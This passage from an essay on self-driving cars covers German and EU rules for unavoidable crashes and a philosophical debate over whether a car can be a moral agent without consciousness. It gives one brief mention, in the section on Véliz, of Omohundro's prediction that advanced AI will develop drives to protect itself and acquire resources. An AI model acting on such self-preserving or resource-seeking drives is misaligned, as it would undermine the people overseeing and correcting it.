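Parliament adopted only part of this in 2021. Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act requires self-driving vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, for example by hitting a parked van rather than a person. If human life is at risk either way, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The Act does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims or the protection of uninvolved people, and it does not require cars to save the larger number of people.

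A 2022 decree added that a car must not rank other people's protection below its occupants' when it can keep the occupants safe only by endangering others. The decree followed a Mercedes representative's public statement that the company's cars would put their occupants first. It rules out the settings of the ethical knob that favor the occupants.

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations. It treated dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management, to be handled with shared ethical principles, and wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) find this approach useful for crashes but object that it gives too little guidance on everyday conflicts, such as whether to cross a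 solid line to overtake a cyclist.

According to Kirchmair in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the EU followed Germany's lead in August 2022 with binding rules in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. Like German law, it forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics or ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside it. The EU's AI Act adds little on this point. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) explains that the act increasingly requires transparency, human oversight and accountability but doesn't prescribe moral rules.

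European law at the start of 2026 therefore barred manufacturers from adopting crash policies that favoured children, executives or their own customers, but it had not settled whether a car could endanger one person to save five.

### Paulo and Kirchmair's proposal, and the case for braking

Paulo, a philosopher, and Kirchmair, a lawyer, want legislators to fill this gap. They argue that a policy deserves more support the more it reflects public preferences and the better it fits established moral theories, and that legislators should turn to human rights when the result is unclear. *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of their book, illustrates this with age. Surveys disagree about whether cars should favour the young. Kantians reject any such preference, while utilitarians may accept it because younger people have more years to lose. The human right to equal treatment then settles the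 question, so cars should ignore age.

Their rules combine several of the candidates. The overarching principle is to reduce risk. Cars should also put people before animals and property, ignore personal characteristics, save the greatest number, respect traffic rules, and limit active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible. They add that regulation "needs to talk to code", meaning that lawmakers must write requirements precise enough for engineers to implement.

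Their own list falls short of that standard, because saving the greatest number and limiting interference conflict whenever a car could swerve away from a group. Hölzer also objects that they leave open how much weight preferences and theories should each have, and that human rights can rule out bad policies without identifying a single good one. He also questions their report that 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's study still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment. He reads the study's supplementary data as showing that 81.6% chose equal treatment. Even if he is right, respondents who used the Moral Machine's sliders still favoured saving more people.

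Hölzer himself proposes a simpler rule, that in a crash the car should brake unless there is a very good reason not to. Current systems cannot always detect how many people are in front of them. A swerve may take the car towards people it has not detected, or off the road, where it could roll over or lose grip. Braking reduces the energy of the collision and adds few new uncertainties. He also expects most trolley-like situations on the road to begin with somebody breaking the law, and doubts that a car should resolve them by endangering people who obeyed the law. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, although he wrote the paper as a doctoral student and states that the views are his own.

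He finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane while a human stays ready to take over. It allows such a car to swerve only under three conditions:

1. Swerving is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
2. It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
3. It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

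These cars are not strictly self-driving, but Hölzer points out that a human cannot take over in the last second before a crash, so their software has to make the same decision.

In the worked example, the regulation, Hölzer's default and minimizing expected harm all lead to braking. With the wall added, they may lead to different choices. Steering into the wall reduces expected deaths from 0.21 to 0.15 but raises the occupant's risk of death from 0.01 to 0.15. If the first condition applies to occupants and other road users separately, the car must brake and leave the pedestrian with a 20% risk of death. If it applies to all of them together, the car may steer into the wall. Hölzer would have the car brake for now, because he thinks software cannot yet reliably predict what happens to a car that leaves the road.

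## The view that ethical decisions need a conscious agent

Many philosophers accept the consciousness requirement, the view that a moral agent must be phenomenally conscious. A self-driving car could obey German and European law and follow every rule that philosophers and engineers have proposed for unavoidable crashes without feeling anything. These philosophers think such a car would never make an ethical decision, however good its rule was.

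Suppose a child runs into the road, and a human driver sees her, brakes and stops a metre short. In the same situation, an empty self-driving car also stops a metre short. People who think ethical decisions require consciousness agree that the driver made an ethical decision and the car did not, but they disagree about what the car lacks.

### Himma on choice, knowledge and accountability

The philosopher Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, begins with a conventional account of agency. People and dogs are agents because they perform acts. A tree grows leaves, but growing them is not an act. A moral agent is also accountable for what it does, and most philosophers think this takes two capacities, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. Himma admits that this account does not mention consciousness, but he argues that it presupposes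 it. In outline:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose freely and must know right from wrong.
2. Free choice involves deliberating about reasons, and only a conscious being can deliberate.
3. Knowing right from wrong involves understanding moral concepts, and only a conscious being can understand them.
4. So only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

Himma's example of an unfree act is a man who lashes out because someone has injected him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. The drug overrides the man's own way of making decisions. Programmers do not control a car in the same way, because the planning software is the only way the car has of making decisions. The programmers also did not know about this girl, and the software calculated that it should brake from the sensor readings at that moment. If free choice only required the immediate cause of an act to be inside the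 agent, the car's braking might count as a free choice, so the argument depends on the claim about deliberation.

Himma divides moral knowledge into four abilities: understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly to clear cases. The car has something like the last two abilities. It detects the girl and assigns a high penalty to any path that crosses hers. But if the engineers gave fire hydrants the same penalty as children, the car would avoid hydrants just as carefully. Nothing in its software would detect the mistake, because only the engineers know why the girl matters more than a hydrant.

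This is a good reason to deny that a present-day car understands what it is doing, but a weaker reason to think that it lacks understanding because it isn't conscious. The car may instead need far more knowledge about children, injury and grief, and someone who rejects the consciousness requirement will say that this would be enough.

Himma has another argument, from accountability:

1. A moral agent is a fit target for praise, blame, reward and punishment.
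2. These responses are rational only towards a being that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.
3. So only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

Scolding or fining the car for hitting the girl would be pointless, but punishment can be pointless even when someone is to blame. A hit-and-run driver who dies of a heart attack that evening can no longer feel shame, but he was still responsible. Himma can answer that the driver was capable of shame when he drove off. Himma then has to explain why this capacity made the driver responsible, rather than the fact that he could see the girl, knew the risk and was able to stop.

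The philosopher Neil Levy argues that responsibility requires only access consciousness, so a driver need not feel anything to be responsible. Madva (2019) argues against him in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*. Himma thinks that machines could be moral agents if they could be conscious.

### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. Her "moral zombie" gives to charity, betrays people and protects the vulnerable, as people do, but never feels guilt or pity. She thinks algorithms are partial moral zombies, because they now make some decisions that people used to make, such as whom to hire, but are otherwise unlike people.

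Her main argument concerns understanding:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, it must understand what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pain or pleasure can understand this.
4. A moral zombie has never felt anything.
5. So a moral zombie is not a moral agent, and neither is an algorithm that feels nothing.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to her reason, since it has no idea what pain is.

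A related argument concerns motivation. It draws on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally:

1. A moral reason is something that matters to the agent who acts on it.
2. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
3. So a being that cannot feel cannot act for moral reasons.

A human driver about to hit a girl flinches because she knows what being hurt is like and wants the girl to be safe. A self-driving car uses the girl's position in a calculation that assigns a large penalty to hitting her. Véliz says that for such a machine, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with a number to rank them.

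Véliz doesn't think people need to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. This makes her claim about understanding more plausible, but it also raises the question of how much experience is enough. The few people born unable to feel physical pain still know fear and grief, so they presumably pass Véliz's test. If someone whose worst experience was mild boredom could still understand why running over a child is terrible, she must have learned most of it from information about other people.

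Véliz's argument succeeds only if knowing that pain is bad for the person who has it requires something like knowing what pain feels like. The philosopher Jen Semler denies this. According to MINT's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, she thinks an entity could have moral understanding without being conscious.

Véliz's argument about motivation is harder to answer by giving the car more information. Even if engineers gave it every fact about children, someone could still ask why any of those facts should matter to the car. An opponent would have to argue that something can matter to an agent that feels nothing, perhaps because the agent reliably protects it and gives up other goals to do so.

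### What a car cannot question

Véliz also argues that algorithms lack autonomy. She considers eight meanings of the word distinguished by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and finds most of them irrelevant to moral agency. One is the ability to move around without help, which a tornado also has. The two she considers relevant are self-governance, which is the ability to choose and endorse one's own values, and reasons-responsiveness, which is the ability to recognise considerations as reasons and to act differently when those reasons differ.

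Véliz points out that a self-driving car can't wake up wanting to see the countryside and refuse to take its owner to work. Véliz also gives the example of some American for-profit colleges, which use algorithms to find customers in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithm doesn't wonder whether it is exploiting these people, and it can't resign.

These limits are real, but they don't come from a lack of feeling. A moral zombie behaves exactly like a person, so it would resign from the college just as readily. The case against counting today's cars as moral agents is therefore stronger than the case against counting moral zombies. Even on most views that don't require consciousness, a car that cannot question its crash policy falls short as a moral agent.

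Véliz argues that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents form a single class, because in her view nothing can identify and solve ethical problems adequately without sentience. If she is right, engineers cannot build an explicit ethical agent first and add sentience later. But a planner that merely calculates expected harm still belongs in a separate class.

### Véliz's answers to her critics

Functionalists about morality think that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. They argue that people already call software intelligent without asking whether it experiences anything, and they see no reason to treat morality differently. Véliz replies that engineers can program only proxies for moral reasons. A robot programmed never to make people cry, for example, might refuse to vaccinate children. Engineers could add an exception for vaccination, but the robot would eventually meet a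 case that nobody had foreseen.

Proxies are a familiar problem in engineering, and training a neural network does not remove the problem, since the reward may also be a poor proxy for what the engineers want. But this argument is about how machines will behave, so it does not apply to a moral zombie, which gets the vaccination case right whenever a person would.

Véliz is more worried about people escaping blame. If the public held an algorithm responsible, the people who designed, commissioned and supervised it could avoid responsibility, and others would have less reason to be careful. Locking up a robot would be only for show, because confinement punishes only someone who values freedom. These concerns are a strong practical reason not to treat cars as moral agents, but they don't show that cars aren't moral agents. A car's maker could also still be to blame even if the car were, just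 as investigators can blame both a bus driver who causes a crash and the company that let him work a double shift.

Another objection is that machines with drives may also have motives. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has predicted that advanced AI systems will develop "basic drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. Véliz thinks the word "drives" is misleading, because hunger motivates a person through how it feels, whereas a machine's "drive" is a step towards a goal that somebody gave it.

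Véliz uses the example of psychopaths to answer another objection, that algorithms lack moral agency because they are not yet intelligent enough. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent but show no remorse or sympathy, and Levy and other philosophers conclude that they are not fully responsible for what they do. But psychopaths are sentient, which makes them awkward evidence for her view. She replies that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, since an agent may also need moral emotions such as guilt, which only a sentient being can have. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who can tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

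That correlation does not show what would happen in a being with no feelings, since everyone in such studies feels something. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes. If the courts are right, a person who understands the rules and can follow them may be a moral agent without any moral emotions, and Véliz would need a different argument that moral agency requires sentience.

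### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. One of them is about moral judgement:

1. Doing the right thing in hard cases takes moral judgement, which nobody can reduce to a finite code.
2. Machines can only apply a code.
3. So machines will make moral mistakes that a person with good judgement would avoid.

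Many traffic situations support the claim about codes. A driver may have to cross a solid line to get round a fallen cyclist, or wait at a green light because a child is hesitating at the kerb. The claim about machines is more doubtful. A neural network trained on millions of hours of driving runs on code, but nobody has given it a list of moral rules. It may learn distinctions that its engineers could not put into words, though whether it learns the right ones is an empirical question.

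The other argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs certain attitudes, such as a desire and a belief, or the thought that something counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines do not have such attitudes.
4. So it is wrong, other things being equal, to let machines decide matters of life and death.

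Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support their argument with an example, which Dombrovszki quotes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). A sociopath joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and fights in a just war. He takes no pleasure in killing, but he never sees the harm he causes as a reason not to cause it. He attacks only legitimate targets and uses no more force than the law allows. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be equally troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

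*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) answers that human soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. A weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason may be morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. The same argument applies to self-driving cars. The car that stopped for the girl was not thinking about her welfare, but it will never tailgate someone out of anger or drive off to avoid arrest.

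### Whether driverless cars are exempt

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser expected driverless cars to do a great deal of good and did not want to condemn them. According to Dombrovszki, they distinguished cars from weapons in two ways. People build cars for a peaceful purpose, and cars rarely make potentially lethal choices, whereas weapons make them continually.

Dombrovszki thinks rarity is a poor basis for an exemption unless someone can say how many lethal decisions a machine may make. He also argues that killing enemy combatants in a just war is legitimate, so a fair comparison would count only the bystanders each machine kills by accident, which would make the difference much smaller. His point about combatants doesn't address the original objection, because the sociopathic soldier kills only legitimate targets and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to how he kills them.

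Even if cars rarely make life-and-death decisions, each one is still unacceptable if it is wrong to make such a decision without the right reasons. These decisions also may not be rare. Crash dilemmas are, but every time a car overtakes a cyclist, it puts the cyclist at some risk for the sake of other people's safety or time. If that counts as a life-and-death decision, cars make such decisions routinely.

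The difference in purpose is more promising. Foot's discussion of double effect shows why it might matter whether someone aims at a death or only foresees it, and a taxi's manufacturer does not aim at anyone's death. But the argument about right reasons concerns the reasons of whoever makes the decision. If the manufacturer's good purpose can make up for the car's lack of reasons, a commander's just purpose could presumably make up for a weapon's. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers the idea that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons, and finds that this gives no grounds for preferring human soldiers.

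Scheutz and Malle, who study how people judge the conduct of robots, describe a car that has no weapons or lethal function but must still choose between actions that could kill someone. A pedestrian steps out in front of it. If the car brakes, it will still hit him and probably kill him. If it steers right, it will bounce off a row of parked cars and kill him anyway. If it steers left, it may cause a worse crash with oncoming traffic.

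Purves, Jenkins and Strawser foresaw that their exemption might fail. They wrote that any machine making morally serious decisions should have to meet a high standard, and added, "It is plausible that no autonomous system could meet this bar." This would not necessarily rule out driverless cars, because the three philosophers regard the lack of right reasons as one consideration that others can outweigh. Suppose a taxi driver stops for children only to protect his licence, but has a fifth as many injury crashes as his colleagues. His firm might reasonably keep him on the road, even if parents would prefer a driver who cared about the children.

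Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is a reason of the same kind. The argument also applies to cars, but it may count for much less against them than against weapons. Passengers and pedestrians both benefit from safer driving, whatever produces it, while an army that protects its own soldiers by using machines may put people on the other side in greater danger.

### Living bodies and individual lives

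Véliz suspects that a feeling machine would need a body like ours, since fear and excitement involve a racing heart and sweating skin. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, examines a stronger position that he calls the Organic view. It combines several claims:

1. A moral agent needs empathic rationality, the ability to reason with a feeling for how others are affected.
2. Empathic rationality requires sentience.
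3. Sentience requires the self-organisation and self-maintenance of a living thing.
4. Machines based on current computing technology do not have these properties.
5. So they cannot be full moral agents.

An organism has to keep itself alive by feeding, repairing its tissues and avoiding injury, so things can go well or badly for it. A robotaxi drives back to its depot when its battery is low because the company wants to use it again, and if the battery runs out on the way, the company bears the loss. On the Organic view, the Monday driver can care about the girl because both are vulnerable living things.

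The claim about living things is the weakest of the five. Bacteria maintain themselves, but few people think they feel anything, so being alive is not enough for sentience. It may not even be necessary, because brains might produce experience through the way they process information, which a computer could in principle copy. Torrance accepts that the Organic view may be wrong, but thinks people who want to build ethical machines should take it seriously.

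The philosopher Robert Sparrow also rejects the idea that engineers can build ethics into a machine, but his argument turns on what ethical problems are like. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. In outline:

1. An ethical dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, as well as for anyone in a similar situation.
2. The force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it.
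3. A machine is not a particular person with a life behind it.
4. So engineers can at best give machines a shallow imitation of ethics.

A woman deciding whether to care for a dying parent at home can ask friends for advice, but they can't settle the matter for her. If a friend who nursed his own father tells her that she will regret staying away, his words carry more weight than the same words from a stranger or a computer. If a driver kills a child, the death becomes part of her life, and she may think about it every day even if nobody blames her. After a fatal robotaxi crash, the company may change the software in thousands of cars overnight, but none of those cars has to live with the death.

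This is a persuasive account of remorse and advice, but it is less relevant to crash policies, which lawmakers deliberately make impersonal so that every car treats people alike. If Sparrow is right, a car never faces a dilemma of its own, but people can still write good or bad rules for it. By this argument, a moral agent also needs more than consciousness, because a machine that had only just begun to feel pain would not yet have a life that gave its moral opinions any weight.

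### Deciding badly and not deciding ethically

The car decides badly if it stops too late and hits the girl, and well if it stops in time, in the same sense that a chess program can make bad or good moves. Someone who thinks ethical decisions require consciousness can accept this and still deny that the car made an ethical decision in either case. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that asking what a driverless car should do may seem as confused as asking what an avalanche should do. They suggest it is clearer to ask which movement of the car would have the morally better outcome, and how the programmers should have designed the car.

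Everyday language hides the difference between machines and agents. Véliz notes that even Sparrow, who denies that autonomous weapons are morally responsible, writes that they can "choose their own targets". The roboticist Noel Sharkey calls such terms linguistic Trojan horses because they bring in human concepts that do not apply to the machine. Some philosophers, however, mean the words literally. Mark Coeckelbergh, for example, writes that with a self-driving car all agency passes to the vehicle.

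The two criticisms call for different evidence and remedies. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg decided badly, and the remedy was better detection. Even a perfect crash record could not refute the claim that such a car makes no ethical decisions at all, and giving the car feelings would not necessarily make it stop sooner.

While the girl is in front of the car, she only needs it to stop. If a human driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and a self-driving car takes half a second, then at 50 km/h the self-driving car starts braking about 14 metres earlier. If that lets it stop in time when a human driver would not, the car is better for her than a driver who loves her, even if it can't care about her.

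The difference may matter more before and after the emergency than during it. A driver who cares about children may slow down because she hears them playing behind a hedge. If she knocks a child over, she may block the lane with her car to protect the child from other traffic, and stay with the child until help comes. Engineers can program a car to do some of this, but only if they think of it or their training data includes it, so Véliz's worry about proxies matters in practice here.

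It also matters to the girl's parents. They can thank the Monday driver, or blame her and perhaps one day forgive her. After a crash with the self-driving car, they would look for a person behind the machine. Some philosophers fear that no person could fairly be held responsible for the harm, a problem known as a responsibility gap.

### Whether anyone could tell

If only a conscious being can make an ethical decision, people need a way to tell which machines are conscious. Nobody can observe another being's experiences directly. People assume that other people are conscious because their bodies, brains and behaviour are similar to their own. A moral zombie would pass any driving test or interview that a person could pass, so behaviour alone could never show whether a machine was conscious.

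A machine's statements about itself are also weak evidence of whether it is conscious. A chatbot learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could produce a moving account of fear whether or not it was afraid. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, argues that what an artificial agent experiences is a separate question from how it appears to us, and that scientists can investigate the first question. They would have to find out which features of living bodies and brains give rise to experience, then look for analogous features in the machine.

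In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) listed properties that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked AI systems for them. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which the Organic view rejects. Someone who thinks that only living things can feel would not be convinced that a machine with every property on the list was conscious.

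Surveys show similar doubt about present AI systems and openness about future ones. In 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The median answers were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. These guesses predate the current generation of models, and most respondents were not experts on consciousness.

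Neither work was about driving software, which gives people even less reason than a chatbot does to suspect that it has feelings. It does not talk about itself or resemble an animal, and engineers can explain its braking without mentioning conscious experience. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an algorithm is sentient, although she thinks caution may be appropriate if machines become very similar to us.

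If regulators treated an unfeeling car as a moral agent, its makers might avoid blame for a child's death. The opposite mistake, treating a car that can feel as a mere tool, might let its owners wrong it every day. The first mistake is much more likely with present cars, so for now regulators have good reason to look for the people responsible for what the car does. That reason may weaken if engineers build cars around general-purpose AI models that can discuss their own conduct, because experts disagree about whether such models feel anything.

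## The view that a moral agent need not be conscious

Some philosophers think people could tell whether a car is a moral agent without knowing whether it feels anything. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define moral agency loosely enough to include software. Jen Semler keeps the usual, more demanding definition and argues that a machine with no experiences could in principle meet it.

### Floridi and Sanders on "mind-less morality"

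Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, count something as an agent if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). The definition does not mention feelings, free will or mental states, and Floridi and Sanders call the result "mind-less morality".

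Whether something meets the definition depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer uses to describe it. A self-driving car is interactive at any sensible level, since it brakes when a girl runs into the road. It is also autonomous in this sense, because its planner keeps recalculating even when nothing around the car changes. Whether it is adaptable is less clear. If the company updates the car's software every month, a passenger who knows the car only by its driving may notice over a year that it has started giving cyclists more room. At that level, the car is adaptable. It is not adaptable at the level of an engineer who can read the code and sees fixed rules that the company replaces with each update.

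Floridi and Sanders then define good and evil by a threshold, which is a limit on the features the observer has chosen. An agent is good if all its actions respect the limit and evil if any action breaks it. They think this works especially well for software, whose features are often numbers. If the limit is a minimum gap of 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, a car that leaves 1.4 metres once in a million passes counts as evil. But people still have to set the limit, and the definition does not help a regulator choose between 1.3 and 1.5 metres.

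As Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, philosophers had already widened the class of moral patients to include animals, but most still reserved moral agency for people. Floridi and Sanders wanted to widen agency to match, so that animals and organisations could be moral agents too. They also separated morality from responsibility, so a car could be evil without being responsible for anything. They admit that counting artificial agents as moral agents is the main "cost" of their approach.

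Critics object that this changes what "moral agent" means. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler calls such accounts highly revisionary. Someone who denies that a car is a moral agent usually means that it cannot act for moral reasons or deserve blame, and Floridi and Sanders could agree. Their "evil" car has broken a safety limit, and an engineer could convey the same thing by calling it unsafe. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also criticises their three criteria and their use of ideas from computer science, such as state transitions, to describe moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how human moral agents differ from computers.

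### Semler's unfeeling robot

Semler imagines a team of computer scientists and philosophers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent. They have very advanced technology, but they cannot give the robot conscious experiences. Semler thinks they could still succeed. She accepts that the robot would need access consciousness, because it has to use information in memory and reasoning, but denies that it would have to feel anything. Other philosophers had already argued that a person can act morally without being conscious of her reasons at the time. Semler's claim is stronger, since her robot never has any experiences.

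She considers four capacities a moral agent needs: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. We can see what these would involve on the road by imagining a future car that is far more capable than today's cars and can discuss its own conduct, but feels nothing.

On the standard philosophical account, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that these states need not feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone can also want a marker for writing on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. A popular theory defines a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. If that theory is right, the future car could want the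 girl in the road to be safe. A critic could object that the people in these examples are conscious, and that their unfelt beliefs may count as beliefs only because they belong to a mind that also feels. Semler answers that none of the leading theories of belief requires this.

Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents because they do not yet have moral concepts. Semler thinks that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. For moral concepts, this includes telling a moral rule from a convention. The future car would have to recognise that driving on the right is a convention, while not running children over is a moral rule. Pain is a harder concept for the car because part of the concept is what pain feels like. Semler replies that nobody has every part of any concept. The car could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing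 pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this is enough for the car to work out its obligations.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She can infer a lot about colours, but he thinks she cannot grasp why some of them calm people, because that depends on how they look. Semler answers that it would be odd to say the woman has no concept of red, and that she can learn which colours calm people and how this works in the brain.

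Semler describes a man with two ways home, one of which is quicker but would injure a bystander. To respond to moral reasons, he has to recognize that the quicker route would injure someone, count that against it, and be able to choose differently if the facts change. A future self-driving car could get the same information from its sensors and use it in the same way.

Véliz thinks a moral agent must also feel the pull of its reasons. Semler replies that this confuses how people usually make moral decisions with how any agent has to make them. People sometimes reason their way to a decision while feeling nothing in particular, or while their feelings pull the other way, and nobody denies that they were responding to reasons. She similarly answers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that if moral judgement can't be reduced to a code, that is a problem for machines that follow a code, whether or not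 they feel anything.

**Moral understanding.** Someone could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding it, so Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a new but similar case. Suppose the future car slows down because children are playing behind a hedge. If it understands why it should, it can explain the reason to its passengers and work out that the same reason applies outside a home for people with dementia. Semler argues that none of this requires conscious experience.

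### Her reply to Véliz, and its limits

Véliz thinks that understanding harm takes some experience of pain or pleasure, though only a little. Semler doubts that so little experience could provide that understanding. Ordinary sadness does not teach people what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does. Yet people who have never been refugees can understand that being one matters morally, and people who have no idea what octopus pain is like still know that it is wrong to harm an octopus. Semler concludes that understanding harm depends on information rather than experience.

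These examples are less convincing than they first seem, because everyone in them has felt something. A woman who has burned her hand may understand octopus suffering by assuming that it is bad in roughly the way her burn was. If she had never felt anything, "the octopus is in pain" might mean no more to her than "the octopus is purple". Semler concedes that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. But she thinks the burden of proof is now on her opponents, who have to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt some pain helps anyone to understand the rest of morality.

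Véliz claims that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. In response, Semler points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people do everything for their own pleasure. If someone can help a stranger simply because it is right, she is not doing it for the pleasant feeling afterwards. An unfeeling agent could therefore want other people to do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, since satisfying them would bring it no pleasure. A defender of Véliz can agree that people do not help strangers in order to feel good, and still think that strangers could not matter to people who felt nothing at all. The two sides disagree about whether a desire is anything more than a state that produces certain actions.

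Semler expects some philosophers to remain unconvinced. P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker, for example, make emotions such as resentment and guilt central to their theories of responsibility. If they are right, an agent could have all four capacities and still not be responsible for what it does.

### Corporations

If corporations are moral agents, there are already moral agents with no feelings of their own. As Semler (2025) explains in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that corporations are genuine agents and that a group can hold a view none of its members holds. Suppose a robotaxi company has a three-member safety board that releases new software if a majority is satisfied on each of three questions.

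| | Are the sensors good enough? | Are the brakes good enough? | Is remote support good enough? | Should the company release the software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Board** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Suppose all three members of a company's board think it should wait to release its self-driving cars, but the board approves the release. If one of the cars then kills someone, people may reasonably blame the company for a decision that no member thought was right. The company feels nothing, which suggests that a moral agent doesn't need to feel anything.

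An obvious reply is that the board's members are conscious. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, finds it plausible that a group can be responsible only if its members are. Each "no" in the table came from someone who, unlike the car's software, could imagine being in a crash. Semler mentions this reply, and her own argument does not depend on corporations.

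The strength of the reply depends on what the members' consciousness contributes. If they only supply accurate judgements about brakes and sensors, instruments that are not conscious could do the same, and it is hard to see why replacing the members with them would make the company less responsible. But the company may be responsible because people inside it understand what a death means and could have stopped the release. In that case, the example of corporations does not help show that a car could be responsible.

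### Bernáth's objections

László Bernáth counts self-driving cars among the autonomous agents he discusses, and he has two ethical objections to holding such machines responsible if they are not conscious. One concerns blame. He defines someone as morally responsible if others could, in principle, appropriately blame her. He describes a woman who admits that she acted badly, understands why others are angry and promises to do better, but feels no guilt or shame. Bernáth thinks her accusers would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since they could simply have told her what was wrong with her action. If she had done something evil, they would stay angry and want her to feel worse. He concludes that blame is meant to cause a painful feeling, which an unconscious machine cannot have.

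Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess have defended corporations against a similar objection. A company can do what guilty people do, such as admit its failures, compensate the victims and change the procedures that led to the harm. Semler accepts that this supports treating companies and artificial agents as responsible, but she doesn't think it gives people everything they want from blame. After an oil spill, people also want somebody to feel terrible. She distinguishes being responsible from being held responsible. On her account, Bernáth's unfeeling woman could be responsible because she understood what she was doing and why it was wrong, but some ways of holding the woman responsible would not work.

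Bernáth also objects that unconscious machines cannot know why moral rules matter. A care robot might follow the rules of good care, even in complicated situations, without knowing why they are good. People know from experience how much indifference and rudeness can hurt. They also change the morality they grew up with because of what they have felt. A driver who has been knocked off a bicycle may stop believing that it is fine to pass cyclists closely. Semler could answer that accident reports might persuade a driver of the same thing, but such reports often fail to persuade people who have never been hit.

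Bernáth also criticises what he considers the most common argument on the other side. He calls it the Extension Argument and finds it in the work of Daniel Dennett and Jaap Hage. In outline:

1. No real difference between people and highly developed unconscious machines matters for responsibility.
2. If there is no such difference, people should decide whom to hold responsible by looking at the consequences.
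3. Holding unconscious machines responsible might turn out to have good consequences overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good consequences overall, beings of that kind are responsible.
5. So unconscious machines might turn out to be responsible.

Hage supports the first premise with science, arguing that physical events explain behaviour without any appeal to felt experience. Bernáth replies that scientists have not shown this. He also sees a tension between the premises. Accepting the first means giving up the widely shared moral conviction that consciousness matters for responsibility, while the second and fourth rely on more controversial moral convictions.

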